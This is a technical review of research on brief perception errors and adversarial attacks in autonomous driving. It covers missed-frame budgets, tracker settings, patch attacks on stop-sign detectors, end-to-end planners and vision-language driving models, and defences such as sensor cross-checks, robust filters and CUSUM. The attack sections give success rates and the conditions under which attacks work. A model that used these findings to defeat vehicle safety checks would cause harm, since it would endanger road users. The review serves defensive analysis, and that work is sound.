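*The missing link* calculates a similar limit for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle from 40 km/h and normally stops 4 m short of it. The lidar detector runs at ten frames a second, and the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Using a physical model and simulation, the researchers found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle. They rounded this up to five frames, added the nine it takes for the tracker to drop the object, and concluded that the detector must miss at least 14 frames to cause a collision.

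In the worst case considered, the car accelerates at 3 m/s² during the interruption, as a cruise controller might on an empty road. If the car held its speed instead, the interruption could last about 1.1 seconds from the same point. Responding cautiously to a lost object therefore lets the car tolerate about six more frames of interruption here.

The count of 14 leaves out the frames that a tracker needs to confirm the vehicle again. If confirmation took four frames, braking would stay interrupted for four frames after detections resumed, so ten consecutive misses would be enough.

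The researchers also estimated how often 14 misses would occur in an approach of 55 frames, optimistically assuming that frames fail independently. Using upper bounds on the miss rate of 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones, they got about one approach in 87,000 and one in 490, respectively. The bound for crowded scenes is higher only because it is based on just 67 frames; the measured miss rate was slightly lower than in ordinary scenes.

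In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used the same nine plus five frames for a camera detector. They estimated that at most about 23% of frames had a dangerous miss, and cautiously treated every such miss as a crash in their safety calculation. If misses were independent at that rate, about 40% of 55-frame approaches would contain at least 14 misses, but only about 4 in 100 million would contain 14 in a row. A budget given as a number of missed frames therefore has to specify whether they are consecutive.

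### Timed outages on a small indoor car

Few experiments vary the length of an outage directly. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) did so with a Quanser QCar 2, a small research car, on an indoor track. The car had a depth camera, which records distance as well as images, and a single-plane lidar. A YOLOv8 network looked for stop signs, and the car braked once it had enough detections and was close enough. A stop succeeded only if the car met a distance limit of 0.60 m, so late braking counted as a failure.

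The researchers overlaid an adversarial patch on the sign for a set time. The table gives the results without any defence.

| Length of the attack | Frames without a detection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1.0 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3.0 s | 48–58 | 100% |

The paper does not state how many trials each row represents. If each row represents ten, the true success rate at half a second could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

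Duration mattered only when the detector lost the sign almost completely. In preliminary tests with a patch over 30% or 60% of the sign, the detector still found the sign sometimes, and those detections were enough for the car to stop every time. The main trials used patches that covered at least 90% of the sign, which is closer to blocking the view of the sign than to putting a small sticker on it.

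The defence, called the Object Distance Correction Algorithm, compares the camera's distance measurement with the lidar's. If the two agree, the camera's value passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the output is

*d* + *w*Δ,

where *d* is the camera's distance, Δ is a predicted correction, and the weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 as the disagreement grows. A small network with 921 adjustable parameters predicts Δ from the latest measurements and from the forecasts of Chronos, a large pretrained model for time series. During training, the researchers also penalised corrected distances that did not fit the car's motion. The lidar only triggers the correction, because its own distances were too noisy to replace the camera's.

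Tsai and colleagues first tested the method on recorded drives with artificially corrupted distances. Under the strongest corruption, the root-mean-square error was 0.60 m with the lidar alone, 0.50 m with Chronos alone, 0.45 m with an extended Kalman filter that combined the sensors, and 0.32 m with the correction. The Kalman filter helped less than the correction, which first checked whether the sensors disagreed. An error of 0.32 m is still more than half of the car's 0.60 m stopping limit.

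In the driving trials, attacks lasted a random time between 0.5 and 3 seconds.

| Condition | Successful stops | Average braking delay in successful stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack, no defence | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack, with correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The correction made a large difference, although the sample size is unclear. The paper describes ten runs per condition with two stops each, which makes 20 stops, not 30. Most of the remaining failures came from 3-second attacks, which were too long for the method to compensate for. In the offline tests, the method forecast only 0.32 seconds ahead.

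These durations may not apply to a road vehicle. Tsai and colleagues recorded their driving data on an indoor track at 1 to 2 m/s. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in a third of a second from 2 m/s and in 2.6 seconds from 35 mph. A half-second outage is therefore longer than the small car's whole stop but only a fifth of the road vehicle's, so in this respect the small car is more sensitive to short outages. However, a road vehicle at 35 mph travels 8 m in half a second, often close to other traffic, and its brakes have to slow a much larger mass. The indoor track also had no glare, rain or long approaches.

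*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) offers a rough comparison from simulated highway driving. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the lidar detections for more than 0.4 seconds, the following car collided in 27.3% of runs, compared with none under normal conditions. The emergency brake treated the returning vehicle as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less frequent, but the gap fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, up from 2.3%.

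The study does not report results separately for shorter and longer outages, so the 0.4 seconds is not a measured limit. A fallback rule that slowed the car when detections became unstable reduced the highway collisions to 9.4% but increased travel time by 6.8%.

### What the traffic situation changes

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, disturbed the camera images that openpilot's cruise control used to estimate this gap. Without safety interventions, the hazard rate was 100% for disturbances in hazardous situations and 3.5% for disturbances at random times.

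The comparison does not isolate the effect of the situation, because the disturbances in the two groups also differed in length. But the random disturbances lasted between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, and more than 96% of them did no harm, so duration alone did not reliably predict harm.

With a simulated driver and emergency braking added, 82.6% of the disturbances in hazardous situations still succeeded, so these interventions prevented about one hazard in six. In an earlier version of the study, interventions prevented 51.3% of the hazards when the emergency brake had its own camera, but only 10.4% when it shared the disturbed camera.

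Chen and colleagues found the same dependence when they falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead. Without interventions, the false distance led to an accident in all 120 runs. Emergency braking prevented every accident when it had an independent sensor, and 19% when it used the false distance. A simulated driver prevented 40% with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, and 53–55% with reaction times of 1 to 2 seconds. These errors lasted as long as the vehicle ahead was within 80 m, so they were not brief.

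Interventions can also interfere with one another. When Chen and colleagues falsified both the distance and the road curvature, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and openpilot's command limits reduced this to 50–52%, which they attribute to the emergency brake overriding the driver's steering. However, the driver and the command limits without emergency braking prevented only 38%, so the limits may be the cause instead.

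A brief error usually ends before the driver can react, so the driver has to deal with its consequences. At 35 mph, a car covers 39 m during a 2.5-second reaction. To stop at the line, the driver of the example car would need to notice the problem about 59 m away, which is farther than any distance in the budget table. When Zhou and colleagues tested a real car with a mock vehicle ahead of it, the collision warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact.

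### Why no single duration is safe

Other researchers have calculated how quickly perception must respond to a hazard. This is closely related to how long an error a vehicle can tolerate, because a detector that misses a new hazard for 0.4 seconds delays the response by at least that long. *COLA* (2023), a study of unusually long processing delays, considers a vehicle ahead that suddenly brakes. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates the longest acceptable processing time for each camera in NVIDIA's driving software.

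The method of Hsiao and colleagues includes the time needed to confirm an object. It takes the total reaction time as

*l* + *K*(*l* − *l*₀),

where *l* is the processing time under consideration, *l*₀ is the current one, and *K* is the number of frames needed for confirmation, which they set to five. If the system currently takes 33 ms per frame, a processing time of 167 ms means a total reaction time of about 0.84 seconds. The distance covered while reacting and braking must then fit within 90% of the available gap.

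| Situation | Longest tolerable delay | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Following 10 m behind a vehicle at 35 km/h | 0.41 s | *COLA* |
| Following 10 m behind a vehicle at 20 km/h | 0.62 s | *COLA* |
| Vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle, 40 mph, front camera | 0.17 s per frame | Hsiao and colleagues |
| Same situation, side cameras | 0.5 s or more per frame | Hsiao and colleagues |
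| No vehicles alongside, 70 mph, side cameras | 1.0 s per frame | Hsiao and colleagues |

The last value is the highest the method allowed. At the other extreme, Hsiao and colleagues found that in some cases where a vehicle at high speed was 30 m behind a slow or stopped object, no frame rate would prevent a collision.

Some errors are harmless however long they last. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates how often perception errors lead to vehicle failures, gives the example of missing a vehicle ahead that is pulling away. It also notes that a false alarm is dangerous if another vehicle is following too closely to react to the braking. How long a false detection can safely last therefore depends on the traffic behind the car and on how long the system takes to accept the detection. The Tesla tested with projected signs in 2020 took under half a second.

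To be safe in every situation, the limit would have to be zero, which no detector can meet. If it were based on an average situation, it would be too long whenever the car was closer or faster than average.

### What a useful measurement would report

A designer can use a published duration only if the study also reports the conditions and results. These include the length of the outage in seconds and frames, the car's speed and distance from the hazard when the outage began, the available braking, the tracker settings, and the outcome of each run. Tsai and colleagues report the duration, the frames lost and the outcome, but not the number of detections the car needed before braking. The 2023 stop-sign study reports speeds, tracker settings and outcomes, but gives average miss rates instead of outage lengths. Reporting the longest gap in each run, a measure Piazzoni and colleagues used, would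 provide the missing information.

The outcome measure should also show how close the car came to failing. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a missed detection by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid a collision, and a persistent false object by the unnecessary braking it causes.

A car approaching the stop sign at 35 mph needs to brake at 4.1 m/s² when it is 30 m from the line. If it continues at constant speed for half a second, it needs 5.5 m/s², which is still within the 6 m/s² available. After a full second it needs 8.5 m/s² and can no longer stop in time. A count of missed stops would show no effect from the half-second delay, but the first measure shows that the delay used up three quarters of the car's braking reserve.

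## Do end-to-end and vision-language driving models filter brief errors too?

These models can filter brief errors, but their design doesn't guarantee it. The time budgets for a stop sign came from settings that a designer can look up, such as the hit count, the reserved age and the gate. An end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns camera images into a planned path, may have none of these settings. Any filtering then comes from the memory the network learned in training, and from the controller and vehicle that carry out its output. Published attacks on these models mostly use patterns that stay in view for seconds, so they are weak evidence about errors that last a few frames.

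### What takes the place of a track

Some driving networks use only the newest image, while others also use a short history. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares the two designs, with histories of up to 16 consecutive frames. A single-frame network computes each path from the newest image alone, so it doesn't filter out a wrong frame. That frame produces one wrong path, which the network replaces when the next correct frame arrives. A network with temporal memory combines the new image with information from earlier ones, which can dilute the error from a wrong frame or preserve it.

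Many systems pass the learned model's output to a conventional controller. SimLingo and TCP, two research driving programs, predict points along a path, and PID controllers convert these into steering and throttle commands. openpilot combines a network that has memory with a conventional steering controller and command limits. These controllers and limits slow the car's response to a wrong path, just as they slow its response to a wrong object track.

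How well these models limit the effect of a brief error depends on how soon the next output arrives. For example, if a model wrongly commands braking, the car could brake at 3.5 m/s² (openpilot's limit) until a correct output replaces the wrong one.

| Time until the next output | Speed lost | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (20 outputs a second) | 0.18 m/s | 0.4 cm |
| 0.5 s (2 outputs a second) | 1.75 m/s | 44 cm |
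| 4 s (one plan followed to its end) | 14 m/s | 28 m |

If a large model needs half a second for each answer, one wrong answer causes an error that lasts half a second, even if only one camera frame was bad.

### Learned memory can smooth an error or keep it

The simplest memory is a running average. If each update keeps 90% of the old memory and adds 10% of the new frame, one wrong frame has a weight of 10% at first and 3.5% ten frames later. Ten wrong frames in a row have a combined weight of 65%. An average over the last four frames gives a wrong frame more weight, 25%, but drops it completely after four frames.

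A trained network combines frames in more complicated ways, so a designer can't read the weight given to each frame from the network's settings. A small part of the memory may also have a large effect on the output.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes how two models build this memory. Both represent the road as a grid of features seen from above. During training, UniAD processes four past frames at each step. BevAD stores the features from one step and retrieves them at the next. With BevAD's approach, each frame's features depend partly on those of the frame before, so there is no fixed limit on how many later frames an error can affect.

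Pedestrian tracking provides the clearest example of a brief error that outlasts its cause. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied trackers that replace the Kalman filter and counters with a learned record of each object, which the network updates in every frame. They argue that this record weakens isolated errors but can also carry corrupted information into later frames.

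In one of their examples, they altered only frame 10 of a video. The tracker, MeMOTR, lost all its tracks in frame 11 and, although the later frames were clean, created no new ones until frame 25. At 20 frames a second, the delay between the altered frame and the first new tracks would be 0.75 seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels 12 m.

A conventional tracker with *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 would not normally drop a track after one bad frame or create one from a single false detection. But a hijacked Kalman track can drift for up to two seconds after the detector recovers, so Bouzidi and colleagues are only partly right that conventional trackers limit brief errors by matching detections afresh in each frame.

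The same study gives mixed evidence on how well learned memory resists simpler attacks. The next table shows MeMOTR's score on a standard measure of tracking quality (higher is better). The "false detections" attack floods the tracker with objects that don't exist, and the "memory" attack targets the learned memory itself.

| Video collection | Clean | False detections | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
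| MOT17 | 67.4 | 42.4 | 41.6 |
| MOT20 | 69.6 | 62.5 | 37.7 |

Bouzidi and colleagues cite the small drop from 69.6 to 62.5 as evidence that advanced trackers can filter out noise that does not persist. But on MOT17 the same simple attack did almost as much damage as the one aimed at memory, so the protection evidently depends on the scene. The videos are of pedestrians, and the researchers altered the images digitally, so the results do not show how often a patch beside a road could have this effect.

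Memory can also be a disadvantage when the camera fails. *ReSMap* (2026) describes a system that builds a road map from camera images and satellite data. The version with memory did better on clean images, but the version without memory did better under severe camera failure. Relative to each version's own scores on clean images, the one with memory lost roughly two to three times as much as the one without. This result applies to lasting failures, because bad features had filled the system's whole short-term history. A single bad frame would have left most of that history intact.

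### Learned counterparts of a gate

Some recent models check information before they store or reuse it. Dey, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *RCT-AD*, say that most models that combine frames do not explicitly test whether each one is reliable. Their model gives every frame a reliability score from 0 to 1, based on five signs:

- agreement with the previous frame
- confidence of the detections
- certainty about what each area of the road contains
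- stability of individual objects
- exposure and sharpness of the image

The model stores a frame in memory if it scores above a threshold. It blends a lower-scoring frame with the most reliable stored frame, weighting each by its score. If the new frame scores 0.3 and the stored one 0.9, the new frame gets a weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. If repeated blending does not raise the score enough, the model uses the stored frame alone.

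This goes further than a standard Kalman filter, whose gain does not depend on the measurement. But the score is designed for blur, poor light and blocked views. An adversarial patch can be sharp and well lit and still produce a confident wrong detection, so it may pass several of the five tests. Comparing each frame with the previous one could expose the first wrong frame, but if that frame passes, the next wrong frame will agree with it. A correct frame can also disagree with the previous one, as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into view. A gate has the same problem with an emergency stop.

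*MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to planning. The model reuses an earlier plan only if it followed the same driving command, such as "left", and belongs to the same continuous sequence. Plans that differ more from the current one get less weight. The model also limits how much memory can change the current plan, and it stores each plan as it was before memory changed it. An error therefore cannot feed back through this part of the model and disappears once its frame leaves memory.

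MomADv2 reduced the average collision rate by 15.6% compared with its predecessor, which reused earlier plans without these checks. The new model also adds a component that refines the planned path, so the memory checks may account for only part of the improvement. The checks mainly guard against outdated plans, so a patch that misleads the model while the command stays the same could pass them.

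### Patches that mislead a model's description of the road

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. In a car, it can describe the scene and recommend an action such as "brake". Two studies from Clemson University tested three such models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in the CARLA simulator.

Both studies used the same two situations. In one, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk, with a patch on a bus shelter. In the other, a car drove along a highway at 85 km/h, with a concrete barrier on its right and a patch on a billboard. An attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended a particular unsafe action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning towards the barrier.

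In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), adversarial patches succeeded in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, depending on the model. Without a patch, the models recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The longest run of wrong recommendations in each trial averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames.

The researchers tested one frame every half second, or one in ten at 20 frames a second, so a run of seven could include many correct frames between the samples. The stated speed, distance and sampling interval also cannot all be exact. The billboard was visible from 80 m away, which a car covers in 3.4 seconds at 85 km/h. That is enough for about seven samples, but the study reports 8 to 12 per trial and an average longest run of 7.8 for LeapVAD on the highway.

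The errors seem to have clustered. If each of ten samples had an independent 75% chance of being wrong, the longest run of errors would average about five. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop these attacks, which is plausible for an error that lasts about three seconds.

They suggest that memory affected the length of the runs. OmniDrive, which they describe as processing each frame independently, had the shortest runs, at 6.2 to 6.9 frames. LeapVAD, which adds stored examples to its prompt, had the longest, at 7.1 to 7.8. The gap is small compared with the variation between trials, and the models differ in many other ways. It is more informative that a model without memory still made errors in sample after sample. The errors could persist without memory because the patch was in view each time.

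The results also show errors that even a perfect object tracker could not correct. On the highway, OmniDrive's descriptions mentioned the barrier in 58.3% of frames, but it recommended turning towards the barrier in 75.6%. Since these figures add up to 133.9%, the model must have mentioned the barrier and still recommended turning towards it in at least a third of frames.

The other study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a patch designed for one model also misleads another. It reports that patches changed the output in the intended direction in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames on the model they were designed for, and in 64.7% to 79.4% on other models. The unsafe action itself was less common, and patches designed for another model produced it in 58.3% to 72.1% of crosswalk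 frames.

Fernandez and colleagues also combined the outputs of several models, but the attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time, so agreement between models is weak protection when one pattern misleads them all.

Neither study reports how often a car hit the pedestrian or the barrier. In the transfer study, the researchers recorded each approach, sampled it and collected the models' recommendations. The studies are evidence of persistent bad advice, but they don't show how a car would have moved if a controller had acted on it.

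### A planner that chooses from a list

Other end-to-end models choose a path from a fixed list of candidates. The network scores each candidate using the camera images, and the car follows the one with the highest score. As with the thresholds that trigger emergency braking, a small change in the scores usually has no effect, but it can switch the car to a very different path if the top two scores are close.

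*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, by digitally adding a patch to a nearby vehicle in the images. DiffusionDrive refines and scores 20 candidates, while the three versions of GTRS score between 4,096 and 16,384. The table gives the share of scenes in which the time to collision fell below a safe limit, and the share with a collision that was the car's fault.

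| Planner | Unsafe time to collision, no patch | Random pattern | Adversarial patch | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch had by far the largest effect on DiffusionDrive. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense include learned scores for collision risk, but these scores do not clearly explain the differences, because GTRS-DP lacks them and its results changed little. The researchers tested each patch on the same recorded scenes they had used to design it, so it might be less effective in new scenes.

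NAVSIM closes only part of the feedback loop. The planner receives images from one moment and produces one path. NAVSIM then simulates the controller and the car's motion along that path, and scores the result against the recorded traffic. The first version evaluates 4 seconds of driving, according to *Driving on Memory* (2026). The planner never receives a new image that could correct its mistake or make it worse.

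A car that replans 20 times a second would follow the wrong path for only a twentieth of a second if the next image were correct. The collision rates instead describe a car that follows one bad path for several seconds, so they overstate the danger of a single wrong frame in a car that keeps replanning. They also leave out any further drift that a patch could cause by staying in view.

### Sustained influence on a car that keeps replanning

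Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tested full closed-loop driving with a system called JackZebra. In CARLA, a car with a screen on its back drove ahead of a car controlled by SimLingo or TCP. Changing patterns on the screen influenced the following car's steering, with the aim of leading it to a different destination while it continued to drive normally.

This worked on 34 of 39 routes with each program. After the pattern changed, the car's steering moved in the intended direction about three quarters of the time. The PID controllers did not prevent the diversion, which is expected when the influence lasts this long.

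Success fell as the routes included more intersections.

| Intersections on the route | SimLingo | TCP | Expected at 92% per intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 10 |

The last column assumes the same independent chance of success at every intersection. It fits the results well, so they give no sign that the influence built up in the model's memory along the way. This is weak evidence, because Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights and narrow roads.

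The screen switched off at red lights and stop signs, and the following car then returned to normal driving. The pattern doesn't seem to have kept affecting either program for long after it disappeared, whereas the pedestrian tracker took 15 frames to recover. But the study did not measure how quickly the car recovered, and recovery is hard to judge when the car is already stopping.

Tests with a small physical car did not answer this question either. Each pattern stayed on for at least 3.4 seconds. In one room, a pattern meant to make the car drive straight followed one that steered it left. The steering angle then averaged 5.3° left, compared with 1.4° right without a pattern. The earlier pattern may still have had some influence, or the newer one may have been inaccurate. In another room, where a straight pattern followed one that steered right, the average was almost the same as normal.

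Lasting errors can also grow in a closed loop. In simulations for *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a continuing disturbance pushed a car increasingly far from its path, eventually by more than 10 m. Some older attack methods mainly made the car freeze.

Persistent patches do not test whether a model filters brief errors, because a model could ignore any single wrong frame and still follow a pattern that stays in view for three seconds. To measure filtering, researchers would have to corrupt one frame, then two, then more, in separate runs, and let the car continue driving on clean images after each corruption. Running the same model with its memory switched off would show how much of the protection, or of the lasting damage, came from memory.

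### A conventional check after the learned model

The planners tested on NAVSIM had no separate check on the path they chose. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding one that does not rely on learning, such as a geometric test for whether the path runs into an obstacle. Such a check could block a dangerous path however long the error behind it lasted, so it would protect the car without filtering errors over time.

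If the check gets obstacle positions from the same affected camera, it may approve the dangerous path. Similarly, emergency braking in the openpilot simulations prevented far fewer accidents when it had no sensor of its own. For vision-language models, even a simple comparison between the description and the recommended action could catch some errors, such as a recommendation to turn towards a barrier included in the description.

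Production systems may already contain such checks. Bouzidi and colleagues name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos as examples of generative models in commercial-grade systems. A car that uses a learned component like these may still have object tracks, independent sensors and fixed rules between that component and the brakes.

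## Can brief errors be filtered harder without making the car slow to react?

Brief errors can be filtered harder, to some extent, without making the car slow to react. Methods for doing this limit the influence of one measurement, add up small errors over time, or compare the detector's output with other information. They all depend on assumptions that some brief errors violate. Waiting for more frames does slow the reaction, because each extra frame delays the response to a real pedestrian as much as the response to a false one.

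### Four frames or ten

Suppose a car drives through a city at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), processes 20 frames a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 15 m to stop once it starts braking. With *H* = 4, the tracker reports a new pedestrian after 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 2.7 m. With *H* = 10, it takes 0.5 seconds, and the car travels 6.7 m. If a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead, the car with *H* = 4 stops just in time, while the car with *H* = 10 hits the pedestrian at about 15 mph.

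The difference grows when the detector misses frames, because every miss restarts the count. If the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability *q*, independently of other frames, the average wait for *H* detections in a row is (*q*^(−*H*) − 1)/(1 − *q*) frames.

| Share of frames with a detection | Average distance travelled, *H* = 4 | Average distance travelled, *H* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
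| 100% | 2.7 m | 6.7 m |
| 90% | 3.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 70% | 7.1 m | 77 m |

At a 70% detection rate, as might happen in poor light, a car with *H* = 10 would often reach the pedestrian before its tracker had created a track. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring, say, only eight detections in ten frames, but the tracker is then also more likely to create tracks for flickering false objects.

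A longer wait helps less when false detections persist from frame to frame. If a false object appears at one spot in a random 10% of frames, a tracker with *H* = 4 creates a false track about every nine minutes, and one with *H* = 10 about every 18 years. But if each false detection has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, 73% of false objects last at least four frames and 39% last at least ten, so raising *H* from 4 to 10 removes only about half of the false tracks.

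A longer reserved age has a similar drawback. With *R* = 6, a false track lasts 0.3 seconds after its last detection. A car that brakes fully for that long loses 1.8 m/s and ends up 0.3 m behind where it would have been. With *R* = 40, the track lasts two seconds. The car loses 12 m/s, almost all of its speed, and ends up 12 m behind, so a following vehicle could run into it. But the same setting would also preserve a real pedestrian's track through a two-second gap in detections.

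### Limiting the influence of one measurement

An outlier-robust filter gives less weight to measurements far from its prediction. The gate and the cap proposed for Apollo's tracker, described earlier, are simple versions. Duran-Martin and colleagues use a smoother one, in which a weight *W* reduces the influence of a measurement far from the prediction. They prove that the influence of one measurement stays limited if *W* is bounded and so is *W*² times the size of the measurement. The proof extends to the linearised filters that engineers use for nonlinear motion.

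One weight that meets both conditions is

*W*² = 1/(1 + *r*²/*c*²),

where *r* is the innovation and *c* is a distance that the designer chooses. The filter divides its assumed noise variance *N* by *W*², so it treats a distant measurement as a noisy one. The table applies this to the tracker from the Kalman filter example, with *c* = 0.5 m.

| Innovation | Shift in position, ordinary filter | Shift in position, weighted filter |
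|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.06 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.15 m | 0.09 m |
| 2 m | 0.60 m | 0.05 m |
| 20 m | 6.0 m | 0.005 m |

A single measurement can now move the settled estimate by at most 9 cm, and the filter handles small errors almost as before. It also reacts in the first frame, so it adds no fixed delay.

The delay returns when an object's velocity really changes suddenly. With these settings, one frame can change the estimated velocity by at most 0.32 m/s, equivalent to an acceleration of 6.3 m/s². A car ahead that makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² changes its velocity by 0.4 m/s per frame, so the filter falls behind until its growing uncertainty raises the gain. A larger *c* would let the filter follow the stop, but brief errors would also change the velocity estimate more.

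The method assumes that bad measurements are rare and lie far from the prediction. A lasting half-metre offset still shifts the estimate, because every new measurement pulls it in the same direction, but the method slows the shift.

### Adding up small errors

A change detector looks for exactly this kind of consistent pull. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. As *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes it, the detector keeps a running total

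*G*ₖ = max(0, *G*ₖ₋₁ + *d*²ₖ − *b*),

where *d*² is the normalised squared innovation that a gate also uses. The constant *b* is slightly larger than the average *d*² of good measurements, so the total normally stays near zero. When it exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets it.

CUSUM does little to detect the half-metre offset in the earlier example. With *b* = 1.5 and no ordinary noise, the total peaks at 3.2 in the second frame and then falls, because the filter's estimate is already moving toward the false position. A threshold low enough to catch this would also cause a false alarm at least once every two seconds.

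CUSUM works much better on a difference that the filter cannot reduce, such as a disagreement between two sensors. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each measure an object's position with a typical error of 0.2 m, so their difference typically varies by 0.28 m, and a patch shifts the camera's measurement by 0.28 m. The next table compares testing each frame on its own with a version of CUSUM that adds up the difference itself, separately in each direction.

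| Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift, single-frame test | Average time to detect the shift, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 s | 2.2 s | 0.5 s |
| 1 hour | 2 minutes | 1.0 s |

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about errors that stay just below the alarm threshold. At false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%, the upper limit on the estimation error is at least twice as large with the single-frame test as with CUSUM. These rates are high for a car. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) defines the false-alarm rate as the inverse of the average number of samples between alarms, so at 20 frames a second even a 1% rate means a false alarm every five seconds on average.

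CUSUM therefore suits small errors that last a second or more. An error lasting three frames would usually end before the alarm. The calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and average zero. A permanent calibration error larger than about 14 cm would slowly accumulate in the sum and trigger the alarm without an attack.

### Does the object move like what the detector calls it?

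Consistency checks use other evidence about an object. Examples include the camera–lidar comparison on the small indoor car and the networks that tested whether a sign was real. Two further checks compare an object's class with its physical behaviour.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, the motion check that hijacked tracks later passed. A small recurrent network predicts an object's class using only the position and size of its bounding box in each frame. If the predicted class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, a "person" who stays in the centre of the image while the car drives at 40 mph is probably a vehicle.

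*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses more kinds of evidence. It estimates each object's size in three dimensions, examines its surface texture, and classifies its behaviour and its interactions with other objects. A statistical model then combines this evidence, links it to earlier frames and suggests a corrected class.

| Check and test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, recorded drives, ordinary patches | 99.6–100% | 5% |
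| PercepGuard, recorded drives, patches designed to evade it | 86–99% | 5% |
| PercepGuard with speed data, simulated drives, patches designed to evade it | 99% | 8% |
| PercepGuard, retested by Yu and colleagues | 95.9% | 23.3% |
| PhySense, three data sets | 99.7–100% | 0–5% |

Man and colleagues credit the speed data with raising detection from 86% to 99%. But the lower figure comes from recorded drives and the higher one from a simulator, so part of the difference may be due to the different test data. In road tests with a screen or a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were pictures of people shown while both cars were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed.

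The false alarms are a bigger obstacle than the missed attacks. With a 5% false alarm rate per object and ten objects in view, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the alarms are independent. The car can't brake for every alarm, but ignoring every object that fails the check would be unsafe.

PercepGuard needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, their videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered almost a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, objects would move much less between the first frame and the fifth, so the network might need more frames to tell a car from a person.

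PhySense takes 0.037 seconds to run, during which a car at 30 mph travels half a metre. In a simulator, adding it changed the car's path by less than 3 cm on average. The 0.037 seconds does not include the frames PhySense needs to observe an object moving before it can recognise the object's behaviour. But much of the protection comes from evidence that takes less time to collect, such as size. Without behaviour, the share of wrong labels PhySense corrected fell from 98% to 83%, and without size it fell to 70%.

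Yu and colleagues also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3 and ran PhySense on the footage afterwards. The results were slightly worse than on the data sets, mainly because passing objects blocked the view. Patterns the team designed to evade PhySense got past it at least once in no more than 12% of cases.

Brief errors can also disturb these checks. Yu and colleagues say one reason for PercepGuard's errors in their retest was that missing frames made cyclists seem to jump forward, so it sometimes mistook them for vehicles. They also suspect that training on boxes distorted by attacks had biased it towards vehicles, so the 23.3% may not apply to the original version.

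Neither check helps when a patch hides an object completely, because there is no class to verify. A false position can also fit the class, as happened with the hijacked tracks. *VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, addresses attacks on tracking by reconstructing an object's parts from the image and matching them against the output of the detector and tracker, which adds evidence beyond motion.

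### False images on the in-car network

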